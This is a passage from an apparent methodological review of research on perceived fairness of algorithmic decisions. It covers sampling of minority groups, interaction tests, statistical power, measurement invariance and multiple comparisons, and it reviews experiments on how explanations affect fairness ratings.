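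Weighting cannot make up for having very few people from a group in the sample. About 11 of the 1,510 Prolific participants had not finished high school. To match the share in the comparison sample, each would have to count as about 15 people, and one careless answer could change the result. These 11 may also differ from other people with little schooling because they use Prolific. After the Sentience Institute weighted its data to census figures, the two samples still differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Most of the questions concerned the moral status and risks of AI, so the gap for fairness questions could be larger or smaller.

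In a balanced sample, researchers recruit equal numbers from the groups they want to compare, such as benefit claimants and other people. This makes the comparison precise, but the overall average doesn't describe any real population unless the researchers weight it. Balancing also helps only the groups they chose to balance. The sample for *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* had 397 women and 395 men, but only 19 non-binary people.

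Charities, libraries and advice centres can introduce researchers to people no panel reaches. This takes time because staff must come to trust the researchers and then do part of the recruiting. People who visit an advice centre may also know more about their rights than those who don't. Local recruitment does not guarantee variety either. Inuwa-Dutse (2023), in *FATE in AI*, used a Nigerian platform to reach people with varying digital literacy, but 88% of the 43 volunteers rated their digital skills as good or excellent and 72% were men.

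For people who read with difficulty, researchers can have an interviewer ask the questions aloud, as Rasel and colleagues planned in Bangladesh, or replace the rating scale with pictures. Interviewers are expensive, and people may answer more politely to a person than to a screen. A row of smiling and frowning faces might measure whether an applicant is happy with a decision instead of whether she finds it fair. If only people with low literacy get the spoken version, researchers cannot separate the effect of literacy from the effect of the format. They could solve this by also giving the spoken version to a random share of confident readers, but they would have to pay for more interviews.

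A survey in several languages needs translation and usually back-translation, in which a second translator who hasn't seen the original translates the text back so that researchers can compare the two versions. Back-translation doubles the translation work and can still miss problems. For example, German has both "fair" and "gerecht", which is closer to "just", and a back-translator could reasonably translate either as "fair". Only a trial with German speakers would show whether the two words lead to different answers.

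Payment and consent also affect who takes part. Tong and colleagues entered participants in a raffle for gift cards, which is a poor offer to someone who has to pay for mobile data. Inuwa-Dutse gave each participant a voucher. Higher pay is fairer, but people who are short of money may then feel unable to refuse, and for benefit claimants the payment might count as income. Claimants may also fear that their answers will reach the agency that decides their case. Researchers need to explain in plain words, and aloud if necessary, who will see the answers and that refusing has no consequences. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, let participants skip any question, a simple safeguard that can leave gaps in the data. Researchers often leave such details out of their papers, which makes it hard to learn from past practice. *Surveys Considered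 Harmful?* (2024), a review of 44 papers on AI surveys, found that they reported consent, payment and recruitment inconsistently.

### When small groups are merged

Even large samples contain few members of some groups. The 12,903 Americans surveyed for *From tools to thieves* (2025) included 79 American Indian or Native American people and 30 Pacific Islanders or Alaska Natives. Researchers often merge small groups into "people of colour" or "non-male" to get categories large enough to analyse.

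Merging racial groups can hide the differences a study set out to find. Suppose 100 Black participants rate a decision's fairness at 2.5 out of 5 on average, 100 Asian participants rate it at 3.5, and White participants rate it at 3.0. If the researchers merge the Black and Asian participants into "people of colour", the merged average is also 3.0. They would then report no difference by race, although both groups differ from White participants by half a point.

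When one group is much larger than the other, the merged result mostly reflects the larger one. If 397 women rated a system 3.0 on average and 19 non-binary people rated it 1.5, the "non-male" average would be 2.93. A reader might take that as evidence about non-binary people, whose average rating was half the women's.

Broad categories also make studies hard to compare. Bosri and colleagues surveyed 777 Americans about automated decisions, and 43% said they belonged to a minority group. Another study could report the same percentage with a very different mix of people. Age brackets cause the same problem. Wardatzky and colleagues found a study whose oldest bracket was "above 30".

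Researchers sometimes have a good reason to merge small groups into "other", since a detailed breakdown of 30 people could identify individuals. Otherwise, they can publish each group's size, average and margin of error, even when the group is too small for a useful statistical test. Later researchers can then pool the figures from several studies, which they cannot do if the groups were merged.

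## How a difference between groups is tested

A study can test whether groups rate a system differently. It can also test whether an explanation changes their ratings by different amounts, which statisticians call an interaction effect. Groups can differ in their ratings without differing in how much an explanation changes them.

*Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* addresses both kinds of question. Participants rated a judge who relied on expertise, AI, or both. Black participants rated the judge's procedure slightly higher than White participants did, at 3.39 against 3.32. This difference was statistically significant, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance would produce one this large less than 5% of the time. The judge's use of AI did not change the two groups' ratings by significantly different amounts (p = 0.087, so chance alone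 would produce a pattern this strong 8.7% of the time). However, the pattern across race and AI use differed between bail and sentencing decisions.

### One equation for both questions

Researchers usually put the two questions into one regression:

Y = b0 + b1·E + b2·G + b3·E·G + error

Y is a person's fairness rating. E is 1 for people who saw an explanation and 0 for the rest. G is 1 for members of the minority and 0 for members of the majority. Filling in the zeros and ones gives the average rating for each of the four combinations. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 7.

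| | No explanation | Explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | b0 = 4.0 | b0 + b1 = 4.6 | b1 = +0.6 |
| Minority | b0 + b2 = 3.7 | b0 + b1 + b2 + b3 = 3.8 | b1 + b3 = +0.1 |

The explanation added 0.6 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority, so b3, which is used to answer the second question, is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5.

The coefficient b2 is the gap only among people who saw no explanation (−0.3), so it does not answer the first question. With half of each group in each condition, the overall averages are 4.30 for the majority and 3.75 for the minority, a gap of −0.55.

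### Significant in one group and not in the other

Suppose 400 people took part in this invented study, 320 from the majority and 80 from the minority, and a random half of each group saw the explanation. The standard deviation of the ratings, which measures their spread around the average, is 1.5 in each of the four resulting subgroups.

To judge whether an estimate could be due to chance, researchers divide it by its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary from sample to sample. The result is called z, and it counts as significant if it is above about 2 or below about −2. For the majority, the standard error is 1.5 × √(1/160 + 1/160) = 0.168. For the minority, it is 1.5 × √(1/40 + 1/40) = 0.335.

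| | Effect of the explanation | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.6 | 0.168 | 3.6 |
| Minority | 0.1 | 0.335 | 0.3 |
| Difference between the two | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.3 |

The third row tests whether the explanation's effect differed between the majority and the minority, and the difference is not significant. Its standard error combines those of the two groups, √(0.168² + 0.335²) = 0.375, and chance alone could easily produce a z of 1.3. A significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in the other, as in the first two rows, is therefore not enough to show that the groups differ.

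The 95% confidence interval for the minority, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.56 to 0.76. It contains the majority's 0.6, so the explanation may have helped both groups equally. It also contains effects below zero, so the explanation may have lowered the minority's ratings. With 40 minority members in each condition, the study is too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

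The same data are enough to answer the first question. The overall gap of −0.55 has a standard error of 0.1875, half that of the interaction, so z is −2.9.

A real interaction can produce the same pattern. In *For Me or Against Me*, participants judged decisions by an AI system or a human resources manager. When the decision was unfavourable, they rated the AI 0.53 points fairer than the manager, which was significant. When it was favourable, they rated the AI 0.31 points lower, which was not. The difference between the two effects is 0.53 − (−0.31) = 0.84, with a standard error of 0.29, so z is 2.9 and the interaction is significant. This experiment compared two kinds of outcome, but the same calculation applies to two groups of people.

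Researchers differ in how strictly they apply the rule. Fu, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *How trust prospectively predicts perceived fairness and learning motivation toward AI teaching assistants*, followed 450 Chinese students over eight weeks. Procedural fairness was a significant predictor of later intrinsic motivation (coefficient 0.16) but not of extrinsic motivation (0.04). They then tested the difference between the coefficients and reported in the abstract that it was not significant.

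Nguyen and Connolly (2025), in *Employees’ Justice Perceptions and Trust in AI Systems for Performance Evaluation*, were less strict. Among the Western men in their survey, those who thought AI-based evaluation was procedurally fair also trusted their organisation more (0.37, significant). Western women showed no such link (−0.01). Nguyen and Connolly acknowledge that the difference was significant only at the looser 10% level, but still interpret it as a finding about men. The evidence was stronger in their Eastern sample, where procedural fairness was linked to trust in AI much more strongly for women (0.55) than for men (0.11), and the direct test of the difference was significant at 5%.

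The mistake can also occur when comparing experiments. In the study by Lima and colleagues, non-White participants rated algorithms that prioritise historically marginalised people as fairer than White participants did when the algorithm advised on bail. In the hiring experiment, race made no significant difference to how people rated the types of algorithm. Lima and colleagues suggest that the results differed because debates about injustice in criminal justice often focus on race, but they analysed the two experiments separately. To show that race matters more for bail than for hiring, they would have to test whether the race interaction itself differed between the two. The bail participants were also about three years older on average and slightly more conservative, so the experiments differed in more than the type of decision.

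### How many people it takes

The usual target for a study is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real and as large as assumed. This requires a standard error small enough that the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. For an interaction, with half of each group seeing the explanation, the standard error is

2σ ÷ √(N × p × (1 − p))

where σ is the standard deviation, N the total number of participants and p the minority's share of them. The invented study had σ = 1.5, N = 400 and p = 0.2, which gives 0.375. To detect a true difference of 0.5, it would have needed 0.5 ÷ 2.8 = 0.179. Its power was only about 27%.

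Solving for N gives about 1,130 people if the groups are equally large and about 1,760 if the split is 80/20. Equal groups require over 600 fewer interviews, but 565 minority participants instead of about 350. If minority participants are hard to find, the larger study may cost less.

Recruiting more majority participants also helps only up to a point, because it does not reduce the standard error for the minority group. With fewer than about 280 minority participants, this study could not reach 80% power however many majority participants it recruited. The survey on cancer prediction models by Tong and colleagues had 12 Black participants.

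Lima and colleagues calculated that they needed 508 people per experiment for 95% power to detect an interaction, and they recruited 600. That figure of 95% does not apply to differences by race, because the calculation was for an interaction between two things they randomised: the type of algorithm, and whether participants first considered how fair hiring or bail decisions are in general. It also assumed a partial eta-squared of 0.04, which roughly means that the interaction explains 4% of the variation left after other effects. The race interactions in the bail experiment were smaller, at 0.02 or 0.03, and White participants outnumbered the others two to one.

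### When a questionnaire works differently in each group

All of this assumes that a rating of 4 means the same thing in both groups. Researchers who test for measurement invariance check that assumption by comparing the parts of this equation across the groups:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is a person's answer to one item, and η (eta) is the perceived fairness that the answer reflects, which nobody can observe directly. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer when η is zero, and the researchers choose what level of perceived fairness counts as zero. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the answer rises when η rises by one, and ε (epsilon) is everything else that affected the answer.

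Researchers test invariance in three steps, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What must match across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong together | Only the general structure |
| Metric | The loadings λ as well | How strongly perceived fairness goes with other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts τ as well | Average scores |

Two groups that find a decision equally fair can still have different average scores if an item's intercept differs between them. In an invented example, a majority and a minority group find a loan decision equally fair, so the average η is zero in both. They rate three items, which all have an intercept of 4.0 in the majority. The third item is "I could have challenged this decision." Many members of the minority have seen appeals fail, so they rate this item lower however fair they find the decision,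 which reduces its intercept in the minority to 2.8. The minority's average score is therefore (4.0 + 4.0 + 2.8) ÷ 3 = 3.6, compared with 4.0 for the majority.

It is wrong to read the gap of 0.4 as a difference in perceived fairness in general. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the gap is still statistically significant, with a z of about 2.7, and a larger sample would only make researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion. The low answers to the third item still matter because they reflect a real experience with appeals, but the average does not show where they came from.

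A shifted intercept matters much less for the second question, about the effect of an explanation. The minority's scores are 0.4 too low both with and without the explanation, so the error cancels when researchers subtract one from the other. Unequal loadings still distort the comparison. Suppose an explanation raises η by 0.6 in both groups, but the loadings are 1.0 in the majority and 0.5 in the minority. The ratings then rise by 0.6 and 0.3, and researchers may report an interaction that does not exist. The top of the scale can cause a similar problem, since people who already answer 6 or 7 can't raise their ratings much.

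The error also cancels only if the explanation does not change the meaning of the items. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) tested invariance between experimental conditions. Each of its 572 participants read that politicians, an algorithm or both together would decide the EU budget, then rated the process. The loadings and intercepts did not all match across the three versions. The mismatch came from an item about citizens' say in the decision, not from the items on whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. The researchers let that item differ between conditions and kept the rest equal.

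Researchers call this compromise partial invariance. According to *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017), they can still compare groups if at least two intercepts per factor match, but they should then compare the model's estimated averages of η. Simple averages of the answers still contain the error.

*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) found that loadings generally matched across racial groups, but response thresholds generally did not. Response thresholds take the place of intercepts when answers are given in categories.

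Researchers force loadings or intercepts to be equal across groups and judge whether the model fits too much worse as a result. They can use a chi-square test or the comparative fit index (CFI), where a drop of less than 0.01 usually counts as acceptable. The two can disagree when a sample includes thousands of people, because the chi-square test then detects differences too small to matter. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates in partially linear double machine learning* (2026) compared 4,649 boys with 4,842 girls. Forcing the intercepts to match raised chi-square by 146 for four restrictions, far more than chance would explain, but lowered the CFI by only 0.004.

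The CFI can miss differences that matter. *Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General AI Self-Efficacy Scale* tested a questionnaire on people's confidence in using AI, which worked equally well for women and men. In the comparison of people with low and high knowledge of AI, the CFI fell by 0.009, just inside the limit. But the loadings were notably lower in the low-knowledge group, and some were negative, which means that people in that group with more confidence tended to give lower answers to those items. If fairness questionnaires have the same problem, scores may mean little for people with low knowledge of AI, whom many of these studies most want to understand.

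Nguyen and Connolly tested whether their perceived fairness items, adapted from Colquitt's workplace scale, were invariant between men and women. They used MICOM, a three-step procedure that researchers should run before comparing groups with this type of model, according to SmartPLS's *Measurement Invariance Assessment (MICOM)*. They report full invariance by gender within both the Eastern and the Western sample. Fu and colleagues tested whether their fairness, trust and motivation items worked the same way at three points in time, and found that the items did, with drops in the CFI of 0.003 and 0.006. Neither study tested invariance by race, disability or digital literacy. Such tests are probably rare, since Tolsdorf and colleagues found that fairness researchers seldom validate their questionnaires at all.

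### Several answers from one person

Many studies ask each participant to judge several cases. Someone who is generous about one loan refusal tends to be generous about the next, so four answers from one person contain less information than single answers from four people. The design effect measures the loss:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per person, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers from the same person. If 400 people each judge four cases and ρ is 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2. For a comparison between groups, the 1,600 answers give as much information as about 1,600 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 730 independent ones. Researchers who ignore this get standard errors that are too small by a factor of √2.2, or about 1.5, so a z that they report as 2.5 should be 1.7.

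The formula also applies to people who resemble each other. Suppose researchers recruit 400 benefit claimants through 20 advice centres, 20 from each, and responses from claimants at the same centre correlate at only 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the 400 claimants provide about as much information as 205 independent ones. This loss is easy to overlook when recruiting through local organisations, and it is a good reason to use many centres with a few people from each.

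A mixed model accounts for repeated answers from the same person by adding a term for each person to the regression. The term is high for generous raters and low for strict ones. Esch et al. used such models in their experiment on resource allocation, which had 929 participants and four scenarios.

Having each person rate a decision both without and with the explanation can also greatly reduce the number of participants needed. Researchers then analyse the change in each person's rating, which cancels out any general tendency to rate generously. If the correlation between a person's two ratings (ρ) is 0.4, the invented study would need about 530 people at an 80/20 split instead of 1,760. However, participants may notice what the researchers changed and adjust their second answer to please them. If one group does this more than another, the result looks the same as an interaction.

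In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) used this before-and-after design with 358 Americans. Participants rated a model's fairness, learned that an equally good model would decide some cases differently, and rated it again without seeing their first answers. The researchers then used a mixed model to test whether ratings changed and whether the change depended on features of the task, such as how much was at stake.

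### Many tests at once

A researcher who compares groups by gender, race, age and education on four parts of perceived fairness runs 16 tests. If no real differences exist and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, m. Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ m, the second with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. If four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.30, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three results are significant. With the Bonferroni correction, the limit would be 0.0125 for all four tests and only the first result would be significant.

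Researchers have to decide which tests to group together when they correct for multiple comparisons. Meyer and colleagues planned two families of tests in advance, with four tests on the ratings and 18 on how people wanted the disagreement between models resolved. Lima and colleagues applied Bonferroni corrections to follow-up comparisons after an overall test was significant at 5%. But they ran 24 overall tests of interactions, covering three characteristics (politics, race and gender) and four ratings in each of two experiments. The race interaction for fairness in the bail experiment has a p-value of about 0.015 and would not be significant after a Holm correction across all 24.

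That may be too harsh, because the four ratings covered different aspects of the same algorithm and the race interaction appeared in all of them. Still, the claim about fairness alone is weaker than the word "significant" suggests.

Repeating a study guards against chance findings better than any statistical correction. Utz, a researcher at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Germany, expected women and men to disagree about an algorithm that favoured men. In the first of two experiments, women and men disagreed about the unbiased algorithm instead. That difference could easily have been due to chance, but the second experiment found it again.

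### When no difference turns up

An explanation may work better for one group than another even when the interaction is not significant. *When AI Fairness Shapes Creativity* (2026), a survey of 214 skilled employees, found that gender did not significantly change how perceived fairness related to attitudes towards AI. The paper takes its findings as a sign of more egalitarian workplaces, in which gender differences become "less salient". A sample of 214 is too small to support that conclusion. If the correlation were 0.5 in one group and 0.3 in the other, a simple test would miss the difference about 60% of the time, even with equal numbers of men and women.

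To show that a difference is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the smallest difference that would matter, ideally before they see the data. They then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that limit on both sides. (An interval of 90% corresponds to two one-sided tests at 5% each.)

Suppose differences below 0.3 points are too small to matter in the invented study. The 90% interval for b3 runs from −1.12 to 0.12. Because it includes zero and extends far below −0.3, the study has neither found a difference nor ruled out one large enough to matter. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.3 points when the true difference is zero, the researchers would need about 3,400 people, split into two equal groups.

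The same caution applies to Meyer and colleagues' finding that ratings did not change significantly after participants learned about the second model (p = 0.703). They concluded that people do not see such disagreement as an overall fairness risk, but the p-value alone cannot support this conclusion. With 358 people who each rated twice, the estimate may be precise enough to exclude a large change, but readers need the confidence interval to judge that.

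### Intersecting identities

People belong to several groups at once, and the effects of belonging to each may not simply add together. Suppose White men rate a system 4.5 on average, and White women and Black men both rate it 4.4. If the effects of race and gender were additive, Black women would rate it 4.3. If their actual average is 3.5, a regression with only separate terms for race and gender cannot capture the extra drop of 0.8. It needs another term for being both Black and a woman, which here equals −0.8.

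Researchers need to test a three-way interaction to find out whether an explanation changes ratings differently for Black women than race and gender would each predict. With equal cells, each added factor doubles the standard error and quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a difference of 0.5, which took 1,130 people in the two-group example, would take about 4,500.

Nguyen and Connolly set out to study gender and culture together, with 80 Eastern women, 60 Eastern men, 87 Western women and 64 Western men. Their main result is that the relationship between procedural fairness and trust in AI differed between women and men in the East but not in the West. Here too, the difference is significant in one group and not in the other. The gender gap in that relationship was 0.44 in the East and −0.10 in the West, and they do not report a test of whether those two gaps differ.

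Researchers can merge small groups to get larger cells, but this hides differences within the merged groups. They can instead use a mixed model, which treats the intersections of race and gender as a sample of groups and pulls extreme averages from very small cells towards what race and gender separately predict. This reduces the risk of reading too much into a few unusual participants, but it also makes a small group that really is unusual look more ordinary than it is.

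### Why group membership does not identify a cause

In the invented study, participants were randomly assigned to see the explanation or not, so any difference within a group between those who saw it and those who did not must be due to the explanation or to chance. Membership in the majority or the minority was not randomly assigned, so the groups may also differ in age, schooling, income, language and past dealings with banks, and any of these could explain the interaction.

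For example, suppose the explanation raises ratings by 0.8 among people who have used AI before and doesn't change anyone else's. If 75% of the majority have used AI, the explanation raises their average rating by 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If only 12.5% of the minority have, it raises theirs by 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1. These are the effects in the worked example, even though the explanation has the same effect on majority and minority members with the same experience.

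Researchers can measure such differences and adjust for them. *Dimensions of diversity in human perceptions of algorithmic fairness* relates people's views to their personal experience with the type of decision, as well as to their age, education, gender, race and politics. A regression that tests an interaction needs both "has used AI" as a control and a term for experience multiplied by E. The control alone accounts for experienced people giving higher or lower ratings in general, but not for the explanation affecting them more.

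In the invented study, this adjustment would rest on little data, because only ten of the 80 minority participants would have used AI before, about five in each condition. The researchers could fit the model, but its estimate for experienced minority participants would come from comparing about five people with five others. They could also adjust only for factors they had measured.

Adjusting for experience with AI also changes what the difference measures. If people in the minority have less experience because they were shut out of the jobs and schools where others gained it, the adjustment removes part of their disadvantage from the result. A bank needs the unadjusted difference to see whom its explanation serves, while a designer deciding whether to offer training or write a different explanation needs both differences.

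Lima and colleagues suggested that the disagreements they found arose because people have different beliefs about who is marginalised. In the bail experiment, White participants were less likely to name racial minorities as marginalised. But participants answered this question after reading about the algorithm and rating it, so their ratings could have influenced their answers. The randomised part of the study offers little support for the explanation, because telling participants that some groups had long suffered discrimination in hiring or bail decisions had no significant effect on how they rated any type of algorithm. Participants may not have believed what they read, or one short text may have been too weak to change their minds.

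## What explanations do to perceived fairness on average

The average effect of explanations is the baseline for judging whether they help one group less than another, but experiments disagree about what that effect is. In some, information about how a system works made no difference to perceived fairness on average, while in another, two extra sentences in a letter raised fairness ratings by more than a point on a seven-point scale. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in what participants learned, what they rated and whether they had anything to lose.

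### Early comparisons of explanation styles

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared explanations based on feature importance, counterfactuals, similar cases and group statistics. Every fictional case ended badly for the person concerned. In one, a car insurer's computer system denies Sarah, a 35-year-old driver, the cheapest premium. The similar-case explanation describes Claire, an earlier customer with nearly the same driving record, who had an accident the following year.

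In the larger of two online experiments, 325 people judged 12 cases each, and every participant saw only one style of explanation or none. The style made little difference, affecting only ratings of whether the factors were appropriate and, for loans only, whether the process was fair. In the smaller experiment, 65 people read about one applicant whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each with a different style of explanation. The style mattered in this experiment, and explanations that cited a similar case got the lowest ratings. Participants consistently rated the process as less fair with these explanations than with counterfactual ones.

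The larger experiment better reflects the situation of a woman who applies to one bank and gets one letter, whereas someone who applies to several lenders can compare their explanations. But it had only 65 people per style, so it could have missed modest differences. Binns and colleagues also interviewed 19 people, some of whom objected to any judgement based on other customers' behaviour. A clearer account of the statistics would presumably not have helped them.

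In 2019, Dodge and colleagues tested whether the same four styles of explanation helped people notice unfairness. They compared their original model for predicting reoffending with a version retrained on adjusted data, which brought the weight on race close to zero (−0.036). Each participant judged six defendants. For two of them, switching the defendant's race could reverse the original model's prediction.

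Participants rated the retrained model as fairer than the original. They also rated predictions that depended on race as less fair, and this gap was wider when the explanation described the individual defendant's case rather than the whole model. Counterfactuals most clearly worked better than feature importance (p = 0.02). Similar cases also seemed to work better than feature importance, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.07).

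Other explanation styles drew attention to different problems. People who saw feature importance commented on how much each factor counted. Almost everyone who questioned the underlying data had seen group statistics or similar cases.

A counterfactual explanation that mentioned race lowered fairness ratings only among people who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants thought using race was fair or had no firm view. The finding is tentative because each of the eight versions of the experiment had only 20 people, and the pattern became significant only after the researchers added participants' views on using race to the analysis.

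### A good result against a transparent system

The participants in those two studies had no stake in the decisions. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* studied 579 Mechanical Turk workers who were led to believe that they did. The researchers told them that an algorithm was deciding who would earn a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks, and then told each worker that they had passed or failed. The researchers explained afterwards that the result was random.

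Before getting their result, the workers saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. In one version, the algorithm made errors for 0.7% of White workers, 6.4% of Asian workers and 14.1% of workers in the "other" category. The rates also differed by gender (2.6% for men and 10.7% for women) and by age. In the other version, every group had an error rate between 6.2% and 6.5%.

Failing lowered workers' fairness ratings by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and unequal error rates lowered them by 0.40 points. These are about 0.69 and 0.26 standard deviations, given a standard deviation of 1.5. A worker's own result therefore affected the rating about two and a half times as much as evidence that the algorithm made more mistakes for some groups than for others.

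That ratio would probably change with different error rates. The table also didn't show whether the errors consisted of failing good workers or passing bad ones, so an older woman could not tell whether the algorithm's mistakes would hurt or help her.

The experiment also varied transparency. Half of the workers read that the organisation published the algorithm's features, optimisation process and accuracy, while the other half read that it published nothing. Transparency changed the average rating by −0.15 (95% confidence interval about −0.38 to 0.07), so any benefit is likely to be tiny.

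However, unequal error rates seem to have lowered ratings more when the organisation was open about its algorithm. Averaged over the other conditions, the coefficients imply a drop of about 0.6 points when it was open and about 0.1 when it was not. The researchers suggest that people expect more fairness from an open organisation. This was one of ten interactions in the same regression, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero, so the result needs to be replicated.

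Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, also found that people rate a decision-maker more favourably when its decision benefits them. In their first experiment, 1,157 people played an online puzzle game in groups, and an AI "manager" supposedly chose the best player for a £0.50 bonus, though the choice was again random. Players who won the bonus rated the manager about 0.47 standard deviations fairer.

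The experiment varied whether a short text described the manager as highly competent or less competent, but it did not vary explanations. Han and colleagues conclude that the description matters most to people who get bad news. It significantly affected fairness ratings among the 779 players who lost and had no significant effect among the 378 who won. But the difference between these two effects was not significant when tested directly.

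In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) varied both the outcome and transparency. They asked 929 adults in Germany to enter their preferences in four scenarios, such as allocating kindergarten places or allotment gardens. Participants got the option they wanted in two of the four. One group saw no explanation, another a short list of the factors that counted, and a third a technical account with a neural network diagram.

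The researchers report Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a model with an effect than a model without it. The Bayes factor was about 10¹⁵³ for the effect of the outcome on procedural fairness. It was close to zero for the effect of transparency, which is strong evidence against that effect. They also found evidence that transparency did not matter more after a bad outcome, although they had expected it to.

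A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence, not the size of an effect, so with over 3,700 sets of ratings, even a moderate effect can produce a very large Bayes factor. Bayes factors also depend on which effect sizes the researchers consider plausible beforehand. If they allow for very large effects, a small real effect can look like no effect. Esch and colleagues used their software's default settings, so their result is better evidence against a large effect of transparency than against a small one.

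The more detailed results also suggest that an average can hide differences. Among participants who did not get what they wanted, those who thought the task required human judgement rated the outcome as less fair than those who saw it as mechanical. This difference was largest in the group given the technical account, and there was no clear difference in the group given the short list.

In both experiments that varied transparency, participants learned how a system worked in general but not why they personally had passed, failed or missed out on a kindergarten place. Neither experiment measured informational fairness. The results therefore do not rule out that people would respond to an explanation of their own outcome.

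### Reasons for an individual decision

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested individual reasons on 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read official letters about three decisions concerning other people: an asylum seeker's request to move to another reception centre, a mother's application for a daycare place and a student's application to a master's programme. Some letters were signed by an official, while others stated that the decision was fully automated.

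The explanations ranged from no reason to a specific account of the case. In the daycare scenario, one letter mentioned only "the applicable regulations". Another added the general rule that places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres. Two others gave this rule and an individual reason. In one, the mother learned that her chosen centres had no free places, and in the other, that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

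The table shows how much each version raised the average fairness rating on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that contained only the decision.

| Reason in the letter | Decision by an official | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| General rule and a counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| General rule and the cause of the decision | +0.82 | +1.22 |

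When no reasons were given, participants rated automated decisions about 0.58 points lower than decisions by an official. When individual reasons were given, the gap shrank to 0.17 points for causes and 0.21 for counterfactuals. Henning and Langenbach tested this change directly and found significant interactions, with z-values of about 3. The remaining gap was less than 0.1 points in the university scenario and 0.26 to 0.36 points in the daycare scenario.

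On these estimates, if a public agency that now sends signed letters without reasons switched to automated letters that give the cause, ratings would rise by 1.22 − 0.58 = 0.64 points. They would rise more, by 0.82 points, if the agency kept its officials and had them give the cause, so most of the benefit comes from the reasons, whoever makes the decision.

The reference to "applicable regulations" also raised ratings, which is less reassuring because it contained almost no information. When an official decided university admissions, it raised ratings more than the actual rule did and about as much as the individual reasons. People may take an official phrase as a sign that somebody followed a procedure. An agency could exploit this, and higher ratings would then be weak evidence that applicants had learned anything.

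*Who Made That Decision and Why?* (2024), a separate experiment on a personnel decision, also found that people rated AI decisions as less fair than human ones and that explanations could narrow or even close the gap. Similar cases and counterfactuals were among the styles that worked. Similar cases did poorly in the early experiments, but those compared them with other styles, so a similar case could be the least convincing of four explanations and still be better than none.

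### Which part of perceived fairness changes

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separated informational from procedural fairness. They recruited 267 people through Prolific to read about a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had rejected. All participants saw which information the bank had requested, such as income and credit score. Some also saw how much each item had counted towards the decision and what would have led to an approval. The researchers chose this combination because 43% of participants in a preliminary study liked it best.

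The explanation had a large effect on informational fairness (partial eta-squared = 0.22, equivalent to a rise of about 1.05 standard deviations). This was larger than the effect of passing or failing in the Mechanical Turk experiment.

The two effects are not directly comparable, because the informational fairness items concern only the information the bank gave. People who have just read an explanation will naturally rate that information higher, whatever they think of the decision.

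For procedural fairness, the chance to contest the decision had a larger effect (partial eta-squared of 0.14). Participants responded about equally well to a right to object and submit new information as to a review by a different person. The item on whether Kim could have the decision corrected changed most, and it was again the item closest to what the researchers had varied.

Ratings of whether Kim had a voice in the process stayed negative even when Kim had the right to contest the decision. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rose from −1.84 to −0.81 with the right to object and to −0.65 with the review. An appeal after the decision apparently did not make up for having no say beforehand.

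Human oversight made no detectable difference, and the data favoured "no effect" over an effect by about seven to one. In this experiment, a bank employee checked a case only when the system was unsure. Many participants wanted more human involvement, so a different arrangement, such as a conversation with an employee, could have done better.

Explanations seem to have had only a limited effect on procedural fairness, mainly by making the process look more consistent. This matters because overall fairness was much more closely linked to procedural fairness than to informational fairness. An extra point of procedural fairness was associated with about 0.87 extra points of overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness. The regression cannot show whether these links are causal. If they are, an explanation that raised only informational fairness, by one point, would raise overall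 fairness by about a quarter of a point.

Henning and Langenbach's results don't fit easily with that estimate. Their participants rated whether the decision was fair and whether the authority had treated the applicant appropriately, not informational fairness, and individual reasons still raised the average by 0.7 to 1.2 points. So explanations can also change judgements of the outcome and the procedure, at least when the reason is a good one.

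### Why the results conflict

The table below compares the effect of getting a good result with the effect of an explanation or of transparency. The figures come from different scales and populations, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Experiment | Favourable outcome | Explanation or transparency |
|---|---|---|
| *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* | +0.69 standard deviations | −0.10 standard deviations, not significant |
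| Han and colleagues | +0.47 standard deviations | Not varied |
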